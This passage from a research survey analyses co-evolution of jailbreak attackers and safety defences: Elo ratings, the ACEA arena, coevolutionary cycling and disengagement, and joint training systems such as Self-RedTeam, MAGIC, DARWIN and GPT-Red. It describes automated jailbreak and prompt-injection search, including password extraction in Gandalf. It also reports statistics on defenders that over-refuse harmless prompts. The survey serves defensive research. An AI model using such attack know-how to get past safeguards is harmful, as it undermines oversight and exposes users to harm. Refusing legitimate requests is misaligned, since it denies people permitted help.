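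Finally, only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so the scale needs an anchor. If attackers and defenders play only their current opponents and stay evenly matched, their ratings can stay flat however much both improve. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which rates 39 language models on ten games, fixes the average rating of a group of unchanged models so that newcomers don't shift the scale. In an arms race, a few frozen attackers and defenders could anchor the scale in the same way.

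Ratings can also reduce the number of matches needed. Plomecka and colleagues played fewer matches between models whose order was already clear, which saved about 62% of the matches. They acknowledge that their overall ranking assumes a single strength per model. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol once had almost the same rating, 247 and 243, but Opus 5 was better at most of the board games and Sol was better at poker and bargaining. Elo ratings are therefore a useful summary of an arms race once the full matrix has ruled out large cycles, but the ratings alone can't rule out those cycles.

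### Separating the attack from the defence

A single cell of the matrix can also be ambiguous. An attack success rate of 20% could mean that the model would answer 80% of the attacker's prompts harmfully without a classifier, and the classifier stops three quarters of these. It could also mean that the model would answer only 20% of the prompts harmfully, and the classifier stops none of them. In the second case, the attacks are much weaker and the classifier is useless.

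*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) proposes a way to measure the two separately. Its Adversarial Co-Evolution Arena connects any attacker and any separate defence, such as a classifier, to a shared model. Each round has four steps.

1. The attacker writes a prompt.
2. The defence blocks it, lets it through or rewrites it.
3. The model answers, even if the defence has blocked the prompt. The arena keeps the answer to a blocked prompt for scoring and never delivers it.
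4. The judge scores both the model's raw answer and whatever the user would have received.

The attacker's score measures how harmful the raw answer was, and the defence's score measures how much of that harm the defence removed. The attacker's score can therefore rise as its prompts get stronger, even when the defence blocks every one.

The arena also records how each round ended: the defence blocked the prompt, the defence altered the answer, the model refused unaided, or the attack succeeded. Shen and colleagues tested a deliberately minimal defence for 30 rounds. No attack succeeded, so its defence rate was 1.000, but it had blocked nothing, and the model had refused all 30 prompts by itself. The attributed defence rate, which counts only rounds in which the defence did something, was 0.000. Another defence blocked all six attacks it faced, and both of its rates were 1.000.

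The choice of model therefore makes a large difference. Attacks on the weakest defence never succeeded with one model behind it and succeeded 70% of the time with another. If the model refuses nearly everything, the arena can't measure what the defence contributes, so a comparison of defences needs a fairly permissive model. It also needs repeated runs, because three runs of 30 rounds with the same attacker, defence and model produced success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. If every attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, a run of 30 would have no successes only about 1.5% of the time. The runs probably differed by more than chance would explain, perhaps because the attacker learns from earlier rounds within each run, so the usual margin of error for a single cell may be too small.

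The strength score measures what a prompt would do if no defence intervened, so a prompt that any classifier would catch can still score highly. If the defence rewrites a prompt, the model answers only the rewritten version, and the strength of the original remains unknown.

### Measuring competitive pressure

Another proposal from 2026 measures how much each side loses because its opponent fights back. Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, take the idea from simulated wargames. They compare what a side achieves against a fully cooperative opponent with what it achieves at co-evolutionary equilibrium, after both sides have adapted to each other:

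movement = *H*(cooperative opponent) − *H*(co-evolutionary equilibrium).

For a jailbreak search, the cooperative opponent would be a model without safeguards. For a safeguard, it would be a user who isn't trying to get around it. Suppose attacks succeed 95% of the time on the unprotected model and 30% at equilibrium. Suppose also that the safeguard judges 98% of ordinary users' requests correctly, and 80% of requests at equilibrium. The attacker has lost 65 percentage points and the defender 18, so the attacker is under much more pressure. Raj and Deb call a contest balanced if both sides lose about the same amount. Balance is a sensible goal for a game, but a developer would want the attackers to lose far more.

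*H* stands for hypervolume, which combines several goals in one number. If we judge a single safeguard by the share of attacks it stops and the share of harmless requests it answers, its hypervolume is the product of the two. A safeguard that stops 90% of attacks and answers 80% of harmless requests scores 0.72, and one that refuses everything scores zero. Unlike an attack success rate alone, this measure penalises over-refusal.

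The measure comes from a position paper with no language-model results, and it may be hard to apply to jailbreaks. A contest that cycles never reaches an equilibrium, so researchers would have to average over a whole cycle or choose a moment arbitrarily. The measure also can't replace the cross-play matrix. In both invented matrices, the attackers succeed 50% of the time against current defenders. If they would succeed 95% of the time against an unprotected model, the defenders lower their success rate by 45 percentage points whether the two sides are improving or cycling.

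Finding the equilibrium would also take a lot of compute. Raj and Deb want to score every attacker against every defender in each generation, so that neither side adapts too closely to a single opponent. With 50 of each, there would be 2,500 pairings per generation, and each would need calls to a language model, which take more compute than a step in a wargame simulator. They expect researchers will have to test only a sample of opponents or estimate some of the results.

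## Cycling, forgetting and convergence

Others worried before Raj and Deb that a population would adapt too closely to one opponent. Researchers in evolutionary computing have known since the 1990s that two populations evolving against each other often fail to improve. They may return to old strategies, lose skills, stop influencing each other or settle at a mediocre level. All these failures arise because a candidate's fitness depends on the opponents it happens to meet.

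### An opponent that finds the flaws

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) showed what researchers hoped to gain from an evolving opponent. Hillis tried to evolve sorting networks, which sort a list with a fixed sequence of comparisons. Each comparison swaps the items in two positions if they are in the wrong order. The aim was to sort any list of 16 items with as few comparisons as possible, and the best human design at the time needed 60.

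With randomly chosen test lists, Hillis's best evolved sorting network needed 65 comparisons. The population kept getting stuck on decent designs. After a few generations, almost every network could sort almost every test list, so the tests barely distinguished better networks from worse ones. Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and its fitness was the number of lists that the opposing network failed to sort. When many networks shared a flaw, lists that exposed it spread through the parasite population, so no imperfect design could dominate for long. The best network from these runs needed 61 comparisons, and each generation took less computing because a few hard tests had replaced many easy ones.

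Hillis could also check that this progress was real. A network that correctly sorts every list of 16 zeros and ones can sort any list of 16 numbers, so 65,536 tests are enough to prove that it works. Nobody has a complete test for safeguards, so it is much harder to notice when a contest between jailbreaks and safeguards goes wrong.

### Four ways to fail

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, connect cycling with intransitive superiority, in which A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. A population can then pass through the same strategies repeatedly, although every step looks like an improvement. They studied this in simple number games. In an invented game of this kind, each player is a pair of numbers, and two players compare only the position in which they differ least. The higher number wins.

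| Player | First number | Second number | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A beats B and B beats C on the second number, while C beats A on the first. If the total measures real quality, a population that moves from B to A to C wins at each step while its quality falls from 14 to 11 to 9. Moving back to B restores the quality and completes the cycle. Watson and Pollack add that contests involving several separate skills can oscillate for this reason alone.

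Forgetting is the loss of an ability to beat earlier opponents. Selection rewards only success against current opponents, so an adaptation that no longer wins contests can disappear. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) gives the example of tennis players who evolve against slow opponents and hit the ball harder and harder while their accuracy, agility and stamina decline. An all-round player could then beat them. Forgetting can lead to cycling if the old opponents come back. In a closed contest they may never return, but published jailbreaks stay online. A safeguard that no longer stops one of them is vulnerable even if the current attack search has stopped producing it.

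Disengagement occurs when one side wins every contest. All the winners then have the same fitness, and so do all the losers, so selection can't favour any individual over others on its side. Cartlidge and Bullock demonstrated this in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003) with two populations of 100-digit binary strings, hosts and parasites, in which the string with more ones wins. The parasites had an advantage because 75% of their mutations produced a one, against 50% for the hosts. In a typical run, the parasites got so far ahead that the two sides disengaged for about 250 generations. With no selection against harmful mutations, both the winners and the losers got worse, drifting towards the level that mutation alone would produce, about 75 ones for the parasites and 50 for the hosts.

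Something similar could happen to a safeguard that stops every attack in its developer's tests. If the developer keeps retraining the model for other reasons, such as making it more helpful, the safeguard may weaken for some time before the attack search finds a prompt that works.

In mediocre stability, both sides settle into a stalemate even though better strategies exist. Cartlidge and Bullock produced this in a matching game, where hosts win by matching a parasite's digits and parasites win by avoiding a match. Each contest involves either the parasite's ones or its zeros, and a host can specialise in one kind of contest or generalise to both. In some runs, the hosts split into two groups of specialists that together won about half their contests. But each host was extremely vulnerable to parasites that played the kind of contest it did not specialise in, and the population never evolved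 the generalist strategy.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct protection against forgetting is a store of past opponents. The "hall of fame" in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (Rosin and Belew, 1997) saves good individuals from earlier generations so that new ones have to beat them too.

The main drawback of testing against old opponents is the extra computation. Suppose a jailbreak search tries 1,000 prompts in each of 100 rounds. Testing them once against the current safeguard takes 100,000 queries, but testing them against the safeguards from every round so far takes about five million. Rosin and Belew's "shared sampling" reduces the number of queries by choosing a small set of strong and varied opponents. Including old opponents also weakens the selection pressure to beat current ones. In Nolfi and Floreano's robot experiments, the group that trained against all previous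 champions sometimes lost to the group that trained only against the latest.

A store is probably more useful to defenders than to attackers. A safeguard has to stop old jailbreaks because people can still send them. An attacker gains little from beating a withdrawn version of a model, unless a later version brings back the same weakness.

Another remedy is to preserve diversity. In resource sharing, which Rosin and Belew call competitive fitness sharing, each opponent is worth one point, split equally among the candidates that beat it. If ten prompts get past the same safeguard, each gets 0.1, while the only prompt to get past another safeguard gets a whole point. This rewards unusual abilities and discourages cycling, but it also produced the two groups of specialists in the matching game. Another method, Pareto coevolution, discards a candidate only if some other candidate does at least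 as well against every opponent and better against at least one. This makes useful adaptations hard to lose. However, Cartlidge warns that the surviving set takes a lot of computation to find and may grow very large, and that the method leaves open which member to use. Choosing a member matters more to a developer, who usually has to deploy one safeguard, than to an attacker, who can try many prompts.

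Diversity also doesn't prevent disengagement. An archive may contain 100 very different prompts, but if the target refuses them all and the judge gives them all the same score, the scores provide no basis for selecting among them.

Cartlidge and Bullock's own remedy is to stop rewarding the stronger side for winning everything. If *x* is a parasite's number of wins divided by the best parasite's number, its fitness is

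*f* = 2*x*/*λ* − *x*²/*λ*².

The setting *λ*, called virulence, determines which win rate earns the most.

| Wins, as a share of the best parasite's | Fitness at *λ* = 1 | Fitness at *λ* = 0.75 | Fitness at *λ* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

With *λ* = 1, the parasite with the most wins is the fittest. With *λ* = 0.75, a parasite does better if it loses some contests, and those losses show which hosts are stronger. The matching game shows how differently this remedy and resource sharing work:

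| | Parasites rewarded for every win (*λ* = 1) | Parasites rewarded for moderate success (*λ* = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No resource sharing | Cycling, with occasional disengagement | Hosts become generalists |
| Resource sharing | Hosts split into two groups of specialists and stay there | Hosts split at first, then become generalists |

Reducing virulence also has a drawback, because the hosts train against weaker opponents than they could have had. With too little virulence, the contest stays close but the populations stop improving. The best setting changes over time, so *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization* (Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud, 2011) used machine learning to adjust it continuously. The formula also can't restart a contest that has already disengaged, because if every parasite wins every time, *x* is 1 for all of them and they still have equal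 fitness.

A developer could use reduced virulence in the laboratory by training attackers against a deliberately weakened safeguard, but nobody would want to deploy that safeguard. Giving losing attackers partial credit may be more practical. AutoDAN does this by scoring the probability of compliance, and ACEA by scoring the answers that blocked prompts would have received. However, prompts may improve on the partial score without getting closer to a real success.

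### Digital Red Queen

The most detailed recent experiment on these problems used Core War, a programming game from 1984, rather than jailbreaks. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model evolve programs for the game, called warriors. Warriors run in the memory of a simulated computer and can overwrite one another's instructions. A warrior wins by making the others crash and being the last one running.

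The experiment starts with one warrior. In each round, a MAP-Elites search looks for a warrior that does well against the first warrior and any earlier champions, and the winner becomes the next champion. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, writes and mutates the warriors. The archive sorts them by how many threads (parallel processes) they start and how much of the memory they use.

A battle between *N* warriors distributes *N* points evenly over its time steps, and the warriors still running at each step share that step's points equally. If a battle lasts *T* steps, the fitness of warrior *i* is

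*F*ᵢ = sum over all steps of (*N*/*T*) × *A*ᵢ / (number of warriors still running),

where *A*ᵢ is 1 while the warrior is running and 0 after it crashes. Suppose two warriors fight for 80,000 steps and one crashes after 20,000. The loser gets 0.25 points and the winner 1.75. A loser that survived for 40,000 steps would get 0.5. Losing warriors can therefore still improve their scores, which makes disengagement less likely.

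Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written Core War warriors. Of these, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But each evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average, so most had learned to exploit their particular training opponent. This resembles jailbreaks that work on one model and fail on the next.

They then ran the full procedure 96 times, starting from different human warriors, and varied the history length *K*, the number of previous champions each new warrior has to face. They measured each champion's generality as the share of 317 human warriors it could beat or tie. Average generality rose over the rounds for every history length, even *K* = 1, where each new warrior faced only the latest champion. One of the better warriors beat 80% of the human ones.

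Champions from different runs also came to behave more alike, getting increasingly similar results against the same human-written warriors, but their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The trend was weak enough to be visible only across many runs, and they estimate that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

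Cycling was measured by counting sets of three champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Increasing *K* from 1 to 10 reduced the number of these cycles by 77%. Preserving diversity also helped, as the search found worse warriors when a single cell replaced the archive, especially in later rounds.

### How much of the convergence is built in

Within each run, champions changed less from one round to the next as the rounds went on. The design would produce some of this slowing even if the arms race were not running out of new ideas. Earlier champions stay fixed as opponents and each round adds one more, so the latest champion is one of two opponents in round 2 and one of ten in round 10. Each addition therefore changes the fitness function less, and Kumar and colleagues call the slowing partly expected for this reason. Each search also starts with all the earlier champions in its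 archive, which may further reduce the need for change.

The runs with *K* = 1 could show how much of the slowing comes from the growing number of opponents, because the newest champion is the only opponent in each round. If champions at *K* = 1 slow down just as much, the number of opponents can't be the main cause. The runs with *K* = 10 offer another check because they lasted more than ten rounds. The newest champion's share of the opposition stops falling once it reaches a tenth, so any slowing after that needs another explanation.

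The design also explains part of the fall in cycles. If every champion beat all its predecessors, no cycle of three could exist. A search with *K* = 10 selects for champions that come close to this, while a search with *K* = 1 selects only for beating the latest champion. The 77% reduction therefore confirms that keeping a store of past opponents reduces cycles, but it doesn't show that adversarial evolution avoids them by itself. The count also measures which champions could beat which, so three champions can form a cycle even if the search never returned to an old strategy.

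The convergence between runs is harder to dismiss, because no run evolved against another run's champions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that all the runs are moving toward one general-purpose way of behaving. But every run used the same fitness rule, instructions and language model, and the shared model could push them in the same direction. The continued variety in the code makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it. High win rates may also produce some of the convergence. Two unrelated warriors that each beat half of the human warriors would have the same result against about 50% of them, but if each beat 90%, they would have the same result against about 82%. This matters only if typical champions win most of their battles.

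In Core War, both sides also play by the same rules, and surviving every opponent has no downside. Even if warriors converge on one robust strategy, safeguards may not, because a safeguard that blocks every attack may also refuse harmless requests.

### Freezing one side

*Digital Red Queen* keeps old champions fixed, so it can't show what difference it makes when an opponent adapts in response. Two 2025 studies compare contests in which both sides adapt with contests in which only one does, much as biologists compared phages evolving against changing and unchanging bacteria.

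Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, simulated a computer network that a red team attacks and a blue team defends. They ran some experiments in which both teams evolved and others in which one team evolved against an opponent that followed fixed, handwritten rules. A team that evolved alone reached higher peak scores and held them for longer. When both teams evolved, their scores fluctuated, but their lowest scores were not as low.

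This doesn't mean co-evolution produces worse teams, because a score of 80 against a weak opponent may reflect less skill than a score of 50 against a strong one. In some of the experiments, randomly generated blue teams already included one with the best possible score against the fixed attacker, so evolution had little left to improve, as with Hillis's networks once they could sort most of the lists. Hemberg and colleagues used populations of only ten and didn't test the evolved teams against outside opponents. A cross-play matrix with both kinds of team would show which were better.

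In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) found a much larger benefit from mutual adaptation. Hill used reinforcement learning to train both sides of a grid game in which an attacker designs and places enemy units and four defenders try to survive. Hill counted how often the two sides used four recognisable tactics, such as flanking, where the attacker places units on both edges of the board at nearly the same time.

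| Tactic | Both sides learn | Opponent acts at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defenders spread out | 92.6% of games | 13.2% |
| Defenders concentrate on one lane | 81.4% | 9.3% |
| Attacker flanks | 94.0% | 13.7% |
| Attacker places one unit behind another | 98.2% | 21.2% |

Some of this gap comes from the length of the games. An attacker facing random defenders won after 14 steps on average, compared with 83 when both sides learned, so it had less time to use any tactic. Even per step, the attacker used its two tactics about four times as often when both sides learned. For the defenders, adjusting for game length widens the gap, because their games against a random attacker were longer, at 216 steps.

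The comparison still can't separate the effect of an opponent's adaptation from the effect of its competence, because the random opponent had never learned anything. A better control would train both sides, then freeze one while the other keeps learning. If tactics kept developing against the frozen expert, competence would explain much of the result. Hill also attributes oscillations in how long the defenders survived to an arms race, but the published curve is an illustration, not a plot of raw data from a run, so it is weak evidence of cycling.

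### Did AutoDAN run out of signal?

AutoDAN may be an example of disengagement in jailbreak search. Liu and colleagues found that it performed poorly against Llama 2 with a robust system prompt, and compared this to the vanishing gradient problem, in which a neural network stops learning because its training signal becomes too small. AutoDAN's target was fixed, so only the attacker could have lost its signal. But a developer who retrained the model on the search's successes would soon have nothing to train on either.

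A low success rate doesn't establish disengagement, because AutoDAN can rank prompts even when they all fail. Its selection rule depends only on the ratios between the prompts' probabilities of eliciting a compliant opening, so making every probability a million times smaller wouldn't change any prompt's chance of being selected. The selection signal disappears only if the system prompt makes the probabilities nearly equal, so that the best prompt in the population is hardly more likely to become a parent than the worst.

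The search could also have failed without losing its fitness signal. It may have become stuck at a local optimum, where no available mutation raised the score, or the scores may have kept rising while the model's answers stayed harmless.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by recording the spread of fitness in every generation, with and without the system prompt. They could also rerun the search with survivors and parents chosen at random. If normal selection beats random selection without the system prompt but not with it, the fitness scores no longer guide the search once the system prompt is added. If selection still raises the scores but no prompt succeeds, the search is more likely to be stuck on a minor peak or guided by a misleading score.

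A success rate near zero is some evidence that the safeguard is strong if the search still had a useful signal and failed anyway. If the search had become a random walk, a different search method might still succeed, as Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attackers did against most of the defences they tested.

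## Systems that train attacker and defender together

Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Rainbow Teaming's prompts after the search had finished, so the defender adapted only once. Several groups have since trained attacker and defender in a single run, where successful attacks soon lead to changes in the defender that affect which attacks succeed next. They hope the defender will encounter during training the attacks that an adversary would otherwise find after release.

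Some of these systems are evolutionary, but most use reinforcement learning. A model writes many outputs, a judge gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. This doesn't require a population, because variation comes from randomness in the model's outputs and the weights carry what the model has learned into the next round.

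### Six designs

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, have a language model write attackers and defenders as short computer programs, which then evolve. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, present Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. The model rewrites a request as an attack, answers it and learns from both results. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, object that training one model for both roles pulls its weights in opposite directions, so they train two models and freeze each while the other learns.

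*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retrains a classifier that screens the language model's prompts, but leaves the model itself unchanged. Its attacker is a growing pool of strategies that the system collects from public sources, mutates and crosses. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa and colleagues), the source of the cross-play matrix for code security, trains four attackers and four defenders by reinforcement learning. Every 50 rounds, it replaces the weakest with a mutated version of a stronger one or a cross between two.

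OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest run. It trained an attacker against a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time, with roughly as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. The attacker mainly produces prompt injections.

| System | Kind of method | What varies | What the next round inherits | Who moves when |
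| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation Model Self-Play | Evolutionary | Programs on both sides | One program per side, or an archive | In turn |
| Self-RedTeam | Reinforcement learning | One model's outputs in two roles | One set of weights | Both roles at every update |
| MAGIC | Reinforcement learning | Outputs of two models | Two sets of weights | In turn |
| DARWIN | Evolutionary attacker, classifier trained on labelled examples | Attack strategies | The strategy pool and the classifier's weights | Attacker, then classifier |
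| Peer Pressure | Reinforcement learning with evolutionary replacement | Four sets of added weights per side | The survivors and their offspring | In turn |
| GPT-Red | Reinforcement learning | Outputs of an attacker and several defenders | All their weights | Together |

Two other reinforcement learning systems are closely related to these. Safety Self-Play, like Self-RedTeam, has one model both attack and defend, but it also stores earlier failures for the defender to practise on again. ACE-Safety trains separate attack and defence models, as MAGIC does, but finds its attacks with a tree search, which explores many branching series of revisions.

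The order of moves affects how fast the selection target shifts. In MAGIC, the attacker faces the same defender for a whole training phase, while in Self-RedTeam the opponent changes at every update. Inheritance affects which strategies each side can lose. Qi and colleagues argue that an attacker which stores its skill in weights may forget old strategies as it learns new ones, whereas DARWIN's pool stores them as text. A strategy enters the pool only if it works well enough on a separate test model, which doesn't change as the classifier improves. The classifier still influences the pool, because DARWIN revises strategies that fail against it and learns which ones to try next.

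### A password game

Dharna and colleagues tested their system on Gandalf, a simple jailbreaking game. The attacker tries to extract a secret password from a language model's system prompt, and extra code helps protect the password. The evolved attackers beat the first six levels of protection but not the seventh. The researchers then selected 18 successful attackers and evolved new defenders against them. Within ten iterations, the defenders had stopped all 18.

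The 18 attackers in the password game did not evolve any further, so only the defender adapted. The 0.3% success rate of attacks on Llama 2 after fine-tuning was also measured without a new search, and a new search brought it back up to 39%. A new search might have raised the attackers' success in the password game too. The system can evolve both sides, and did so in a pursuit game in which one player chases another. In two of the game's three versions, the evolved programs outplayed strong strategies designed by people.

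The three versions differ in what they keep. The simplest keeps one program per side and tries to improve it. Another keeps programs that differ from one another, however badly they play. The quality-diversity version pursues both aims without the fixed grid of MAP-Elites. It converts each new program into a list of numbers that represents its text and uses this to find the most similar programs in the archive. A language model then decides whether the new program is meaningfully different. If it is, it joins the archive. If not, it must beat its nearest neighbour to replace it.

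This removes a limitation of Rainbow Teaming, in which someone had to choose the categories in advance. But one patch may still stop attackers with very different code, just as one repair may stop prompts with different labels.

### The price of refusing

If the attacker sends only harmful prompts, the defender can win by refusing everything. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC prevent this with nearly the same scoring rule. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker rewrites these too, so that they look suspicious. The defender gains points for a safe reply and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and loses them for doing the opposite. If each part is worth one point, the defender's score is:

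| | Defender refuses | Defender answers safely | Defender answers harmfully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful prompt | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless prompt | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A defender that always refuses gets the maximum score of 2 when every prompt is harmful. When half the prompts are harmless, it averages 1, while a defender that can tell the two kinds apart still averages 2. In both systems, the attacker also gains when the defender refuses a harmless prompt, so it can look for over-refusal as a weakness.

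The other designs discourage over-refusal in different ways. DARWIN disguises harmless prompts with the same strategies as harmful ones, so the classifier can't just learn to block every disguised prompt. Pahwa and colleagues subtract points for false alarms, and GPT-Red's defenders have to complete their assigned task as well as resist the attack.

Training on harmless prompts, including disguised ones, makes DARWIN's classifier much less likely to block them. The classifier lets through 80% of the harmless prompts in one test of over-refusal. When Qi and colleagues stopped disguising harmless prompts in training, the share fell to 59%, and when they left harmless prompts out altogether, it fell to 25%. Both changes also raised the share of harmful prompts that the classifier caught, so a test using only attacks would have favored the version that blocked the most harmless prompts.

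Self-RedTeam also blocked more jailbreaks in a version that refused more harmless prompts. Its models normally reason in private before they attack or reply. Training Llama 3.1 without this reasoning cut attack success from 67.5% to 2.4% on a set of jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection, but the share of harmless, jailbreak-like prompts it answered also fell, from 98% to 53%. With private reasoning, the trained model answered 94% of these harmless prompts, and 21% of the jailbreaks succeeded.

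Training through self-play can also make a model worse at ordinary conversation. Self-play alone cut a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a test of conversational quality from 36.9 to 21.0. Liu, Jiang and colleagues raised the score to 38.1 by mixing normal conversations into the training, but attack success on WildJailbreak was then 37%, compared with 27% for self-play alone.

### Against an opponent that stands still

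Self-RedTeam compares its co-trained defender with one trained on a fixed set of prompts, although the natural control for mutual adaptation is a frozen attacker. The table gives attack success rates for five models, all trained with normal conversations mixed in.

| Model | WildJailbreak, fixed prompts | WildJailbreak, self-play | HarmBench, fixed prompts | HarmBench, self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
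| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 65.5% | 53.9% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 56.6% | 48.9% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.5% | 37.2% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.9% | 21.4% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 with its safety training removed | 43.2% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 22.1% |

Self-play improved all five models' scores on WildJailbreak by 4 to 19 points. On HarmBench, another collection of jailbreaks, it made little difference except to the model without safety training. The original requests used in training also came from WildJailbreak, though they did not include the test jailbreaks, so part of the gain on WildJailbreak may come from familiar subject matter. The self-play models also answered slightly fewer harmless prompts.

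The baseline also had no attacker. Self-play gave the defender about 50% more training examples, which the attacker wrote. A frozen attacker could also have written extra examples, so the table can't show how much of the gain depends on the attacker adapting.

Wen and colleagues did include a frozen attacker, and their result is surprising. These are their figures for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

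| Training | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Harmless but suspicious prompts answered | Plain harmless prompts answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Harmful requests without an attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

Training against the adapting attacker left the model easier to jailbreak than training against the frozen one, but the model refused fewer harmless prompts. Wen and colleagues see this as a better balance, but whether it is depends on which harmless prompts are counted. Raj and Deb's hypervolume rises when a model stops more attacks or answers more harmless prompts. With the suspicious-looking prompts, the defender trained against the frozen attacker scores 0.80 and MAGIC's scores 0.78. With the plain prompts, the frozen attacker's defender scores 0.71 and MAGIC's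 scores 0.76. These results are weak evidence that the attacker has to adapt.

DARWIN has the best controls, because Qi and colleagues gave every version the same budget and number of training samples. They measured the average share of harmful prompts that each classifier caught on nine fixed benchmarks.

| How the classifier trained | Harmful prompts caught |
| --- | --- |
| On a fixed set of attacks from the final attacker | 89.6% |
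| On new attacks from a frozen attacker with 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| On new attacks from a frozen attacker with 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| On attacks from an attacker that evolved without feedback from the classifier | 91.7% |
| On attacks from an attacker that evolved with this feedback | 95.0% |

The last two rows come close to the control that the test for co-evolution requires. The attacker kept changing in both, but it responded to this particular classifier only in the last row. That response reduced the share of prompts the classifier missed from 8.3% to 5.0%. The attacker that evolved without feedback was also slightly less useful than one frozen in its final form, so a changing attacker isn't enough by itself.

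*Peer Pressure* reports a similar result for code security. When populations adapted on both sides, the defender's score on unfamiliar applications rose from 59.3% to 64.8%. Against a frozen attacker, it reached only 60.8%. With a single attacker and a single defender adapting to each other, it reached 61.4%, less than the 62.2% for a group of four that trained without each other. The full gain therefore required both mutual adaptation and a population.

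Pahwa and colleagues also ran the algorithm on jailbreaks, with attackers that rewrite prompts and defenders that act as classifiers. Attacks succeeded 36.0% of the time without a classifier, 8.2% with one from a single co-trained pair and 4.6% with one from the populations. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.1% to 3.8%. The researchers trained with one judge and tested with another, so errors specific to the training judge can't explain the improvement.

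OpenAI compared defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning with defenders trained against attackers whose weights were frozen. Some of the frozen attackers could try out attacks on the defender before choosing one. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on tests that were not part of training.

The attacker seems to need a changing opponent even more than the defender does. In Self-RedTeam's experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed defender ended up using one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play. Wallace and colleagues also found that attacks narrowed when only the attacker learned, and that such attackers did worse against defenders they hadn't trained against. Training with a single defender often narrowed the attacks even when that defender was also learning, so OpenAI used many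 defenders with different strengths. In one run against nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

Pahwa and colleagues found something similar when they stopped replacing the weakest members and stopped favouring variety. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points, and the attackers used about three of the six recorded kinds of concealment instead of five.

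### Round by round

In a smaller controlled run, OpenAI tracked the attack success rate from step to step. It fell when the defender learned to stop a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. The saved versions suggest that both sides made progress rather than repeating a cycle. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, and the defender's robustness on separate tests rose fairly steadily.

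DARWIN's contest also resembles the steady-progress matrix. The attacker with 150 strategies got 84% of its attacks past the classifier from the 50-strategy stage, and later classifiers were better at stopping earlier attackers. The attacker's progress, unlike the classifier's, is partly built into the design, since a pool that grows and keeps its effective strategies is unlikely to get worse against old opponents.

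Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC's attackers and defenders from different stages against each other on 320 harmful requests. Here, by contrast, the attacker improved early on, but the defender adapted quickly and the attacker then made less and less progress. They interpret this as the contest settling into an equilibrium.

It could also be disengagement. MAGIC's attacker writes several attacks on each request, and its training signal is

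(reward of this attack − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose four attacks score 2, −2, −2 and −2. Their average is −1, so the algorithm makes the first attack more likely and the others less likely. If the defender refuses all four and each scores −2, none differs from the average and the attacker learns nothing from them, even if one came much closer to success than the others.

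Pahwa and colleagues base their rewards on the confidence of their four defenders, so an attack that makes a defender less sure earns a higher reward even if the defender still catches it. If the defenders simply voted on whether a program was safe, there would be only five possible results, and many different attacks would tie. AutoDAN's fitness function gives partial credit in much the same way.

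During Self-RedTeam's training, the defender improves from a poor start until almost all its replies are harmless, while the attacker succeeds less and less. As with MAGIC, a perfect defender would produce these curves, but so would an attacker that had stopped learning. Pahwa and colleagues warn that a defender's training reward keeps rising when its attacker stalls.

### A safety argument from game theory

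Self-RedTeam has a theorem about what would happen if training reached a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to pick each move at random a third of the time. If one player favoured rock instead, the other could gain by favouring paper.

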